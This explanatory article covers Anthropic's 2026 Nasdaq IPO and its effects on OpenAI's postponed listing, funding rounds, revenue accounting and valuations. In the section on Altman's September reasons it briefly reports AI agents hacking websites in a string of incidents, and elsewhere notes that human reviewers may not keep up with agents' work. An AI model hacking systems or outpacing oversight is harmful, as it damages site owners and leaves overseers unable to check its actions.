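# Effects of Anthropic's 2026 IPO on OpenAI and the frontier AI race

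## How frontier AI companies raise money, and where Anthropic and OpenAI stood in spring 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general AI models of a given time. Few companies do this work, because the chips and data centres it needs cost tens of billions of dollars a year. For most of their history, both raised that money by selling shares privately to investment funds and large technology companies. In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public on the Nasdaq exchange, while OpenAI was still private. Judging how that sale affected OpenAI has to start with what each company earned beforehand, what it had promised to spend, and the price investors had last paid for its shares.

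### The two companies

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, the older of the two companies, as a non-profit research laboratory in 2015. It launched the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. The original non-profit now controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that runs the business (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI closes record-breaking $122B funding round that brings its valuation to $852B*, 2026). A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so the great majority of users paid nothing. OpenAI also sells Codex, a tool that writes software, and charges other companies to run its models inside their products. Businesses provided a little over 40% of its revenue, and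 OpenAI expected that share to reach half by the end of the year.

Seven former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. By September 2026 it employed 5,300 people, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Its models are called Claude, and its best-known products are Claude Code, for programmers, and Cowork, for office work. Its main customers are companies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put their share of revenue at 80% in January 2026, according to CRN's *Anthropic Raises $65B As It Scales Partnerships*. Anthropic too is a public benefit corporation, but its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes some unusual additions to that structure. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board, and from the listing onward a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most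 other matters, so outside investors get a claim on future profits but very little control.

### Why the money has to come first

A frontier developer must pay for compute, or processing capacity, long before it knows how much it can sell. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years, and that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, revenue could pass $1 trillion by the time a new data centre opened. But if the company ordered compute on that scale and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could stop it from going bankrupt, Amodei said in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported. Being wrong about the growth rate by a single year would be enough to bankrupt it.

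Ordering too little compute is also costly, because a company that runs short must rent more at short notice. Anthropic did so in the third quarter of 2026, spending $5.0 billion on short-term compute that cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to company accounts cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

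In early 2026 the two companies seemed to be answering this problem differently. OpenAI had announced partnerships in 2025 for more than 30 gigawatts of capacity, while Anthropic reportedly planned at least ten, according to The Decoder, which took Amodei's warnings about bankruptcy as a criticism of OpenAI. (Data centres are measured by the electricity they draw; one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) But by November Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months and the rest spread over the years to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its customers had made no matching commitment; they can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

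Outside investors carry that risk, and many of them are also suppliers. In June 2026, for example, Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at about $74 billion on paper. Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade, and Amazon resells Claude to its business customers. Nvidia likewise invests in OpenAI and makes most of the chips OpenAI uses. Some of the money these suppliers invest comes back to them as sales, so they may accept a higher share price than an investor who sells nothing to the company would.

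### The terms of a share sale

An invented company, Harbour, can illustrate the financial terms. Its founders, staff and early backers hold 80 million shares. In a funding round, Harbour sells 20 million new shares to private investors at $50 each, raising $1 billion in exchange for a fifth of the company. Its valuation is the $50 price multiplied by all 100 million shares, or $5 billion, even though investors paid only $1 billion in the round. Announcements usually call this figure "post-money" because it includes the new cash; the "pre-money" valuation is $4 billion. If Harbour has promised its staff another 10 million shares, its fully diluted valuation, which counts those shares too, is $5.5 billion.

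Harbour may not receive even the $1 billion all at once. Its investors could pay $600 million at a first close and promise the other $400 million for later, perhaps only if the company meets a condition.

In an initial public offering, or IPO, Harbour would sell shares to anyone who wanted them. Selling ten million new shares at $80 each would raise $800 million. The shares would then trade on an exchange, where the company's valuation would change by the minute. US law first requires the company to file a registration document, Form S-1, containing its accounts and the risks it faces. Harbour's S-1 might show, for example, that one customer supplies 40% of its sales. A company can submit a draft in confidence so that the regulator can review it before competitors read it. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted such a draft, saying that this gave it the option to go public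 and that it had not yet decided the price or number of shares.

Annualized revenue is sales over a short period, scaled up to a year. If Harbour sells $100 million of services in December, its annualized revenue is $1.2 billion. But if its sales rose steadily from January to reach that level, it took in only about $650 million during the year. Anthropic had a similarly wide gap. Its revenue in 2025 was about $4.6 billion, while the annualized figure it gave at the time was above $9 billion, according to Dong Jing (董静) in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, an October 2026 article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Dong quotes the finance professor Aswath Damodaran, who compared the fixation on annualized revenue to studying a kindergartner's report card.

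If Harbour earns $650 million in revenue in a year and spends $900 million on computing, salaries and other running costs, it has an operating loss of $250 million. If $100 million of those costs is pay in the form of shares, Harbour may also publish an "adjusted" operating loss of $150 million, which excludes that pay. A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue, and it allows a rough comparison between companies of different sizes. Harbour's multiple is about 7.7 on the year's actual revenue and about 4.2 on annualized revenue, so a multiple means little unless the reader knows which revenue figure was used.

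### Two ways to book the same sale

Revenue also depends on how a company records its sales through partners. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider such as Amazon, the provider keeps $20, and the developer has $70 of other costs.

| | Sale booked in full | Only the seller's share booked |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Developer's revenue | $100 | $80 |
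| Provider's cut, listed as a cost | $20 | – |
| Other costs | $70 | $70 |
| Operating profit | $10 | $10 |

The two developers have the same profit and cash, but the first reports 25% more revenue. If customers pay $10 billion through the provider in a year, the first developer reports revenue of $10 billion and the second reports $8 billion. An investor who pays 20 times revenue without checking the accounting method would value the same business at $200 billion under the first method and $160 billion under the second.

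Anthropic books the full value of sales made through cloud marketplaces, while OpenAI books only its own share of some of them. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna traces the difference to which company is the principal in a sale, with control of the customer relationship and responsibility for delivering the product, and which is only an agent. Anthropic regards itself as the principal. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, but the choice matters a great deal for Anthropic because nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, according to Nolan.

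In September 2026, news outlets widely reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $70 billion. Mills (2026) later explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the figure was $50 billion by OpenAI's own method, and that the higher number was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's method for investors who wanted a direct comparison. Dong reports that investors who tried the conversion themselves concluded they lacked the information to do it accurately.

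### What a down round does

A down round is a sale of new shares at a lower price than investors paid in the previous round. A company can have a down round even as its announced valuation rises, because that valuation can include the new cash. Suppose Harbour, last valued at $5 billion, raises another $1 billion and announces a valuation of $5.5 billion. Without the new cash, its existing 100 million shares are worth $4.5 billion, or $45 each, which is less than the $50 the last investors paid.

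Now suppose the share price falls by half, to $25. Harbour must issue 40 million shares instead of 20 million to raise its $1 billion, which leaves existing holders with 71% of the company instead of 83%. This reduction in their stake is called dilution. Every funding round causes some dilution, and a lower share price causes more.

Price-protection clauses can make it worse for everyone who lacks one. Private investors often hold preferred shares, which convert into ordinary shares at an agreed price, and the clause lowers that price if the company later sells shares more cheaply. Under the harshest version, a full ratchet, the investors who bought 20 million Harbour shares at $50 may convert as though they had paid $25, and so receive 40 million. Harbour then has 160 million shares, and the founders, staff and early backers, who owned 80% of the company before the down round, own half.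 A milder and more common version uses a weighted average:

new conversion price = old price × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

Here A is the number of shares before the sale, B the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and C the number it actually bought. For Harbour that gives $50 × (100 + 20) ÷ (100 + 40), or $42.86, and the protected investors receive about 3.3 million extra shares rather than 20 million.

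A fall in the share price can also hurt employees who hold options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. An employee with options at $50 gains nothing from using them when the shares trade at $25. The options are worthless unless the price recovers, and a competitor whose shares are rising can make that employee a better offer.

A down round also signals weakness, and the damage from that is harder to measure. Suppliers build data centres for a frontier developer in return for payments promised years ahead, and they have reason to reconsider once its own investors have lowered its valuation. Companies therefore try to avoid down rounds, for instance by holding the share price steady and giving new investors first claim on the proceeds if the company is sold. Still, a strong business can survive one. Facebook sold shares at a $10 billion valuation in 2009, two years after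 Microsoft had invested at $15 billion.

### Prices and sales in spring 2026

OpenAI closed its largest funding round on 31 March 2026, with $122 billion in commitments at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. On 28 May, Anthropic announced its Series H, its last private round before its IPO, which raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier valuations in the table come from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) for OpenAI and Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* for Anthropic.

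| Date of round | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $157bn | |
| March 2025 | $300bn | $61.5bn |
| September 2025 | | $183bn |
| February 2026 | | $380bn |
| March 2026 | $852bn | |
| May 2026 | | $965bn |

In March 2025, investors valued OpenAI at almost five times as much as Anthropic. When OpenAI's 2026 round closed, it was valued at a little over twice as much, and eight weeks later Anthropic's valuation was 13% higher than OpenAI's. Anthropic's shares began to trade almost six months after that, so the listing cannot explain why it overtook OpenAI.

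In March, OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month, a rate of about $6 billion a quarter. Anthropic took in $4.731 billion from January to March and $11.555 billion from April to June, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo's figures imply that Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.67 billion in the first quarter. OpenAI's March announcement did not include a profit or loss figure.

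Anthropic was valued lower relative to sales, at about 21 times its annualized revenue, which had passed $47 billion in May. OpenAI was valued at about 36 times its revenue in March. Much of that gap may come from accounting differences. The autumn restatement raised OpenAI's revenue from $50 billion to $70 billion, and raising its March revenue by the same proportion lowers its multiple to about 25. This correction is rough because the share of OpenAI's sales going through partners may have changed between March and September.

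Neither company's announced total was all new cash. Anthropic's $65 billion included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon pledged $50 billion of OpenAI's total, while Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, pledged $30 billion each. But $35 billion of Amazon's pledge, more than a quarter of the round, depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to go public regardless of what Anthropic did.

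## June to September 2026: OpenAI postpones its listing

OpenAI spent the first half of 2026 preparing an IPO, but by mid-September Altman had ruled one out for that year. Anthropic's listing cannot have caused the postponement, because its shares began to trade more than two months later. It is harder to determine whether the prospect of that listing played a part.

### A date that was never firm

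OpenAI's target date for an IPO had wavered between late 2026 and 2027 from the start. In October 2025, Reuters reported that the company was preparing an IPO that could value it at up to $1 trillion. The report, carried by The Japan Times (2025), said that chief financial officer Sarah Friar was telling associates to expect a listing in 2027, while some advisers thought late 2026 more likely. On a podcast that December, Altman said he was "0%" excited about running a public company (Fortune, 2025). Even so, by January OpenAI was holding informal talks with banks about a listing in the fourth quarter of 2026, and Fortune (2026) described it as racing to list before Anthropic.

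At least one analyst thought a fourth-quarter listing unrealistic well before OpenAI gave up on it. Rolfes (2026), in *OpenAI*, a note for the research firm PitchBook dated 28 April, expected a listing in mid- to late 2027. OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets after losing coding and business customers to Anthropic. It had also promised suppliers about $1.15 trillion for infrastructure. This included $60 billion a year to Oracle from 2027, more than OpenAI's projected net revenue for that year. Rolfes argued that investors would want several more quarters of good results before they believed such commitments could ever produce cash. If Rolfes is right, Anthropic had already made a quick listing harder for OpenAI through its software sales rather than its IPO.

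On 8 June, a week after Anthropic announced its draft S-1, OpenAI confirmed that it had submitted one too. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). It had not decided when to list, and said it might "be a while" because some unspecified plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. OpenAI published this three days before SpaceX priced its shares, so some of its hesitation predates the market trouble that later reports blamed.

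### SpaceX's shares and the June report

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company, sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each on 11 June. The sale raised $75 billion, more than double what the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). The banks running the sale then used an option to buy extra shares at the same price, which brought the total to $86.2 billion, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The shares rose 19% on their first day of trading, according to Michigan Public (2026), and kept rising for a few days before falling.

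The table compares SpaceX's share price with its offer price. The July prices come from *AI独角兽IPO盛宴按下暂停键* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界. The article also gives a higher peak than the table does.

| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June (offer) | $135 | |
| 12 June (first day) | $160.95 | +19% |
| 16 June (peak) | $201.80 | +49% |
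| 25 June | $153 | +13% |
| 15 July | under $135 | below for the first time |
| 31 July | $108 | −20% |

On 25 June, The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027 to list. Its unnamed sources said that advisers had offered Altman a choice between listing in 2027 at $1 trillion and listing sooner for less, and that he had called any valuation below $1 trillion a nonstarter. According to Quartz's summary (2026), the advisers cited SpaceX's falling shares and volatile technology stocks, and doubted that retail investors would want OpenAI's shares at that price. The Brazilian business site NeoFeed, drawing on the same report, ranked SpaceX as the main factor.

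The fall in SpaceX's shares only partly explains the postponement. They had dropped 24% from their peak in nine days, but on the day of the report they were still 13% above the offer price. Such a drop would make any banker nervous, but it would not normally stop a company willing to accept a lower price. Altman would not accept less than $1 trillion, which was 17% above OpenAI's March valuation and about 42 times its annualized revenue that month. OpenAI's accounts were also poor, with Quartz giving a net loss of $38.5 billion for 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion.

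Outside estimates were much lower. 金融界 quotes a Fidelity Securities report that put a realistic valuation for OpenAI nearer to $700–800 billion. A listing in that range would have meant selling shares for less than investors had paid in March. OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 when SpaceX's shares fell well below their offer price in July, but that fall may help explain why OpenAI did not change its mind.

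The day after the Times report, shares in SoftBank fell by more than 12%, partly because technology shares were falling across Asia and Europe (Quartz, 2026). The Japanese group expected its total investment in OpenAI to reach about $65 billion by October, and it had taken a short-term bridge loan of $40 billion, due in March 2027. Earlier in June, SoftBank had tried to borrow at least $6 billion more against its OpenAI shares, but lenders balked because they could not tell what shares in a private company were worth. A listing would have given the shares a market price. The delay left one of OpenAI's largest backers without a convenient way to raise cash, a few months before OpenAI went back to private investors for its autumn funding round.

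### Altman's reasons in September

In an interview on 11 September, Altman told Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, that OpenAI would not go public yet. "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public," he said, "given everything happening with safety". When she pressed him on the year, he answered "not 2026". By then, AI agents had hacked websites in a string of incidents, and on 8 September a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The day after the interview, Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

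Altman said that OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. He added that industry and governments had to work out how to cooperate, and that society needed to come to terms with the models "at each level of capability". He said that OpenAI had discussed pausing when its models reached new levels, and he defended its awkward non-profit structure because it allowed decisions that were not obviously good for shareholders. He seems to have meant that a company answerable to the stock market would find it harder to pause.

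Fortune said in the headline of a later article that markets "aren't the culprit". This goes further than the article's quotations from Altman, who offers safety as a reason but doesn't deny anything the Times had reported in June. In the article, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) called the safety fears valid but wondered whether apocalyptic fears about the future are easier to talk about than concerns about the present.

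The order of events also counts against safety as the original reason. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, points out that the planned listing date had been 2027 for months while the explanation changed from valuation to readiness to safety. The resignation and the public alarm that followed it came in September, long after OpenAI's advisers had laid out the choice between waiting and accepting a lower price. Amodei, who was at least as alarmed as Altman, went ahead with Anthropic's IPO. Anthropic's founders had arranged to keep most of the votes after listing, which arguably gave them less to fear from shareholders, but OpenAI's non-profit already gave it similar protection, as Altman himself was arguing.

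Safety may well have been a sincere reason for OpenAI to stay private through the autumn, but money better explains its decision in June. The reports describe a specific offer and refusal, though they rely on anonymous sources.

### Anthropic goes ahead

Anthropic did not explain why it wanted to list first. Its June announcement mentioned only market conditions and "other factors", so the motives reported in the press are interpretations. Miami Herald suggested that the first company to list would set the benchmark for valuing the others, and that enthusiasm for AI might fade before a later one could list. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) predicted that the first to list would have an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and staff.

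Anthropic's timetable slipped too. On 2 June, Axios wrote in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that the company could be trading by mid-August if it moved as fast as SpaceX had. By 13 August, people were talking about October instead. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported that six of Anthropic's backers had told the Financial Times they expected a valuation of $2 trillion, about double the valuation in the May round and 43 times Anthropic's last disclosed revenue. As existing shareholders, the backers had an interest in a high figure, and Anthropic had not endorsed this one. Bloomberg reported on 21 August, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the company expected to raise at least as much as SpaceX, but that its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, had avoided discussing valuation in investor briefings.

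By then SpaceX's shares had been below their offer price for much of the summer. Anthropic faced the same nervous market as OpenAI but continued with its IPO plans, which suggests that market conditions were not what held OpenAI back. Anthropic's investors were talking about twice its last valuation, while OpenAI would have struggled to match its own.

### Whether it pays to list first

An early listing can use up money that a rival will need. SpaceX had raised $86 billion, Anthropic wanted at least $75 billion, and OpenAI's preliminary discussions in 2025 had started at $60 billion. The total is more than $220 billion, over seven times what Saudi Aramco raised, and investors may not want three large holdings in AI. On the day Anthropic filed, Fortune (2026) reported speculation that the listing could dampen demand for shares in OpenAI, its less profitable rival.

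The first company to list also shapes how investors judge the next. Lise Buyer, who advises companies on IPOs, told Morningstar that the first gets to define "the playing field", meaning which businesses count as comparable and which measures of success matter (*What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*). The next company must accept those terms or explain why it deserves different ones. Rolfes had made the same point in April. He thought Anthropic would set a standard that OpenAI could not meet, because Anthropic had higher gross margins (more revenue left after the direct cost of running its models) and about a twelfth of OpenAI's infrastructure obligations. By November, Anthropic's own obligations had passed $900 billion, so that comparison was out of date.

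But a reference price can help the company that lists second. If investors had paid 43 times revenue for Anthropic and applied the same multiple to OpenAI's annualized March sales of $24 billion, OpenAI would have been worth just over $1 trillion, almost exactly Altman's figure. At the multiple of 21 that Anthropic's private investors paid in May, it would have been worth about $500 billion. These estimates are crude because investors pay a lower multiple for slower growth and larger losses, and the two companies count revenue differently. Even so, a highly successful Anthropic IPO was probably OpenAI's best route to a $1 trillion valuation, provided investors saw the two businesses as similar.

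A bad debut by Anthropic would have hurt both companies. The ride-hailing company Lyft had a poor debut in 2019, and two months later its larger competitor Uber had to cut its target valuation, according to *After SpaceX, Why Is Anthropic Rushing to Go Public?*, an article on the blog of the broker Vested Finance. Waiting a year gives market sentiment time to recover, and Buyer notes that the second company can also learn from the first company's difficulties.

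Axios thought the question overrated because Wall Street already knew both companies well. That was reasonable on 2 June, when OpenAI seemed likely to publish its S-1 at about the same time as Anthropic. It is less convincing for a gap of several months, during which investors could read Anthropic's full accounts but only leaks about OpenAI's.

The best argument for OpenAI's delay was that its accounts might improve. Listing in the first half of 2027, its later target, would let it show perhaps three more quarters of results than listing in autumn 2026. But it had to fund its operations during those quarters without money from a listing, and without the part of Amazon's pledge that an IPO would have released. Rolfes told Morningstar that a delay would hurt OpenAI more than anyone else, because it was already under pressure to raise capital and needed public investors to fund its losses.

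## October to mid-November 2026: Anthropic publishes its accounts and OpenAI's funding round shrinks

Having postponed its listing until 2027, OpenAI went back to private investors in the autumn and sought as much as $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By mid-November it had accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion and raised half the money. Over the same weeks, Anthropic published its accounts for the first time and prepared to sell shares on Nasdaq. Anthropic's listing came too late to have caused OpenAI's difficulties, but investors had expected it since June, and some may have been saving money for it.

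### A $20 billion correction

On 29 September, Mills's *Scoop* (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at nearly $70 billion and reported that its sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. That would have made OpenAI's revenue about equal to Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

Nine days later, on 8 October, a source told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a lower figure for its September annualized revenue, almost $50 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. The higher figure came from counting sales through partners the way Anthropic does.

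OpenAI's quarterly results fit the lower figure of $50 billion in annualized revenue and make $70 billion implausible under the company's own accounting method. Its revenue from July to September was $10 billion. Annualized revenue of $50 billion implies about $4.2 billion in September, which leaves an average of $2.9 billion a month in July and August. Annualized revenue of $70 billion would imply $5.8 billion in September and only $2.1 billion a month in July and August, less than OpenAI had averaged in the spring.

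The gap between the two figures is still surprisingly wide. If customers were paying $70 billion a year and OpenAI was booking $50 billion, its partners were keeping $20 billion. About half of OpenAI's booked revenue came from consumers, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). If those consumers paid OpenAI directly, business customers were paying $45 billion, of which OpenAI booked $25 billion, and the partners kept at least 44 cents of every dollar they charged. Either OpenAI receives a small part of what some partners charge, or the restated revenue figure is generous.

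Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that people took the discrepancy as an admission that AI companies' business models were weaker than their leaders had claimed. That reading goes too far, because OpenAI's customers were paying just as much after the correction as before it. But an investor who had valued the company on the higher figure had good reason to reconsider, since a valuation of $1.4 trillion is 20 times $70 billion and 28 times $50 billion.

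Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reported that the news also pushed down AI shares the same day. Weak AI shares were later cited as one reason for OpenAI's smaller funding round, and OpenAI's own revenue figures had contributed to that weakness.

### A lower valuation

By 24 October OpenAI had lowered its proposed valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, while still seeking up to $30 billion. Investors from the United Arab Emirates and Coatue, an American technology investment firm, were leading the round, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). Dina's sources called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO, which suggests that OpenAI was raising money more by choice than from need. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026)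 concluded that OpenAI got its money but not on the terms it wanted.

Reports disagree about whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money. AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026) describes it as a pre-money figure, but the Financial Times called it post-money. The difference is small for a $20 billion round. OpenAI's existing shares would be worth $1.25 trillion if the figure is pre-money and $1.23 trillion if it is post-money, which is 47% or 44% more than the $852 billion at which the March round closed.

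The new valuation was also still high relative to sales. It was 11% lower than the first proposal, while the annualized revenue behind it had shrunk by 29%. A valuation of 20 times the corrected revenue would have been $1 trillion. The correction came about two weeks before the cut and may well have contributed to it.

### Anthropic publishes its accounts

Two days later, on 26 October, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed its S-1 publicly and would list under the symbol ANT. It had not yet set a price or a number of shares. Press reports suggested the sale could raise up to $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion (Ortutay and Condon, 2026, *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*).

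Anthropic's S-1 showed revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). In the second quarter the company made an operating profit of $974 million. By the end of September it had more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, including about 250 who had spent more than $10 million, according to Rijo. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, which on the usual definition means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

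The accounts also showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, nearly all of it caused by a rise in Anthropic's own value. The company had borrowed from investors by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Suppose that Harbour, the invented company from earlier, borrows $100 million on notes that convert into two million shares. If each share rises from $50 to $80, the notes are worth $160 million, and Harbour has to record the extra $60 million as a loss even though it hasn't paid anyone. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that this kind of charge made up $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss over the first nine months of 2026. Its operating losses over those nine months were about $1.3 billion.

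Anthropic's cash position was much better than its net loss suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company had raised $141 billion over its lifetime, still had $131 billion, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic owed suppliers about $70 billion over the next twelve months, so it could have met those bills without an IPO. The IPO would help it pay for the years after that.

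Anthropic warned in the filing that its revenue growth would slow, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026). Growth could hardly have continued at its earlier pace. Revenue had risen 144% between the first and second quarters, and two more quarters at that rate would have taken it to about $69 billion in the fourth quarter alone.

Investors also faced some less familiar risks. According to Franzen, Anthropic wrote that it was unclear when an AI agent's actions could legally bind the organization using it, and that human reviewers might be unable to keep up with agents' work. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is recursive self-improvement. He writes that Anthropic claimed it would lose to its rivals without it, and that the company presented slowing AI development as something for the whole industry to do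 rather than Anthropic alone. He also thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal business.

### Anthropic's third quarter

The accounts in the October filing ran to the end of June. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), submitted on 2 November, added accounts for the three months to September. No auditor had yet checked the new figures.

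Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter and about twelve times the figure a year earlier. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple sales in a year, but it was a third of the previous quarter's rate. Running costs grew faster than sales, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and the company went from a profit in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

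The loss was largely due to the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on expensive short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. The charge involved no cash, and without it Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Excluding share-based pay as well, Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 15%, or a profit of about $2.5 billion. That profit was slightly higher than in the second quarter, but the margin had fallen from 19%.

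Lower prices on new models and discounts in contracts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be behind this. OpenAI, whose funding round was going badly, had been cutting prices aggressively, so it was probably responsible for some of the pressure on Anthropic.

In the week between the original filing and the amendment, Anthropic's promised payments to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, Rijo found. Anthropic also added a warning about its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards it requires for more powerful models. The company's internal estimates suggested that it might "imminently" reach the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress.

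### OpenAI's investors reach their deadline

OpenAI had asked investors to commit by 30 October, three days before Anthropic published its third-quarter results. Some reduced their planned investments, and commitments came to about $11 billion. OpenAI cut its target from about $30 billion to $20 billion and planned to approach wealthy individuals and family offices, which invest for rich families. The Financial Times first reported the cut, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

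The same article links the smaller target to a bad week for AI shares. Investors had begun to question whether the largest cloud companies would earn enough from the data centres and chips they were buying. Several big technology companies reported or forecast less investment spending than analysts had expected, and AI shares fell sharply on the day of OpenAI's deadline. Such a fall makes a private round harder to fill because listed AI shares become cheaper and can be sold at any time, while OpenAI shares bought at a fixed price may be hard to resell before the company lists.

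Anthropic's coming IPO was another possible reason. People had speculated about it since June, but the article does not mention it. A fund with a limit on its holdings in AI companies might have bought fewer shares from OpenAI in October to leave room for Anthropic's in November.

The $20 billion was only a goal, and OpenAI had not publicly confirmed the round (EconoTimes, *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). On 6 November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the company had raised the first $11 billion. In March, investors had committed $122 billion to OpenAI.

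### OpenAI's third quarter

On 10 November OpenAI told its investors that revenue had reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up almost 50% from $6.7 billion in the second, when it had grown by 18%. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said the week before that business sales doubled during the quarter and now made up more than half of revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). If business sales doubled to about $5 billion, they accounted for roughly three-quarters of the increase in revenue.

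OpenAI's adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion. Revenue grew faster, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. These figures exclude stock-based pay, which added $2.6 billion and brought the latest quarter's loss to $13.5 billion.

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0bn | $16.96bn |
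| Growth on the previous quarter | almost 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9bn | about +$2.5bn |
| Operating result including pay in shares | −$13.5bn | −$0.567bn |
| Where the figures come from | press reports | unaudited accounts in a regulatory filing |

OpenAI lost $13.5 billion, about 24 times Anthropic's loss of $567 million. Both numbers are reasonable, but the ratio is a poor way to compare the companies.

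Anthropic's figure comes from a document it is legally responsible for, with notes explaining how the company calculated it. OpenAI's comes from investor documents seen by The Wall Street Journal and from people who spoke to reporters. OpenAI's $13.5 billion is the sum of two reported amounts, and the company may have left other costs out of its adjusted loss. Anthropic's $567 million includes the $2.0 billion donation charge.

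The ratio is also unstable because Anthropic was close to breaking even. If Anthropic's costs had been $300 million lower, OpenAI's loss would have been about 50 times as large as Anthropic's. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made a profit and there would be no ratio of losses. A more useful measure is the difference between their operating results, where OpenAI's was about $13 billion worse in a single quarter, with or without share-based pay. Different ways of booking partner sales do not explain the gap, because they change revenue and costs by the same amount.

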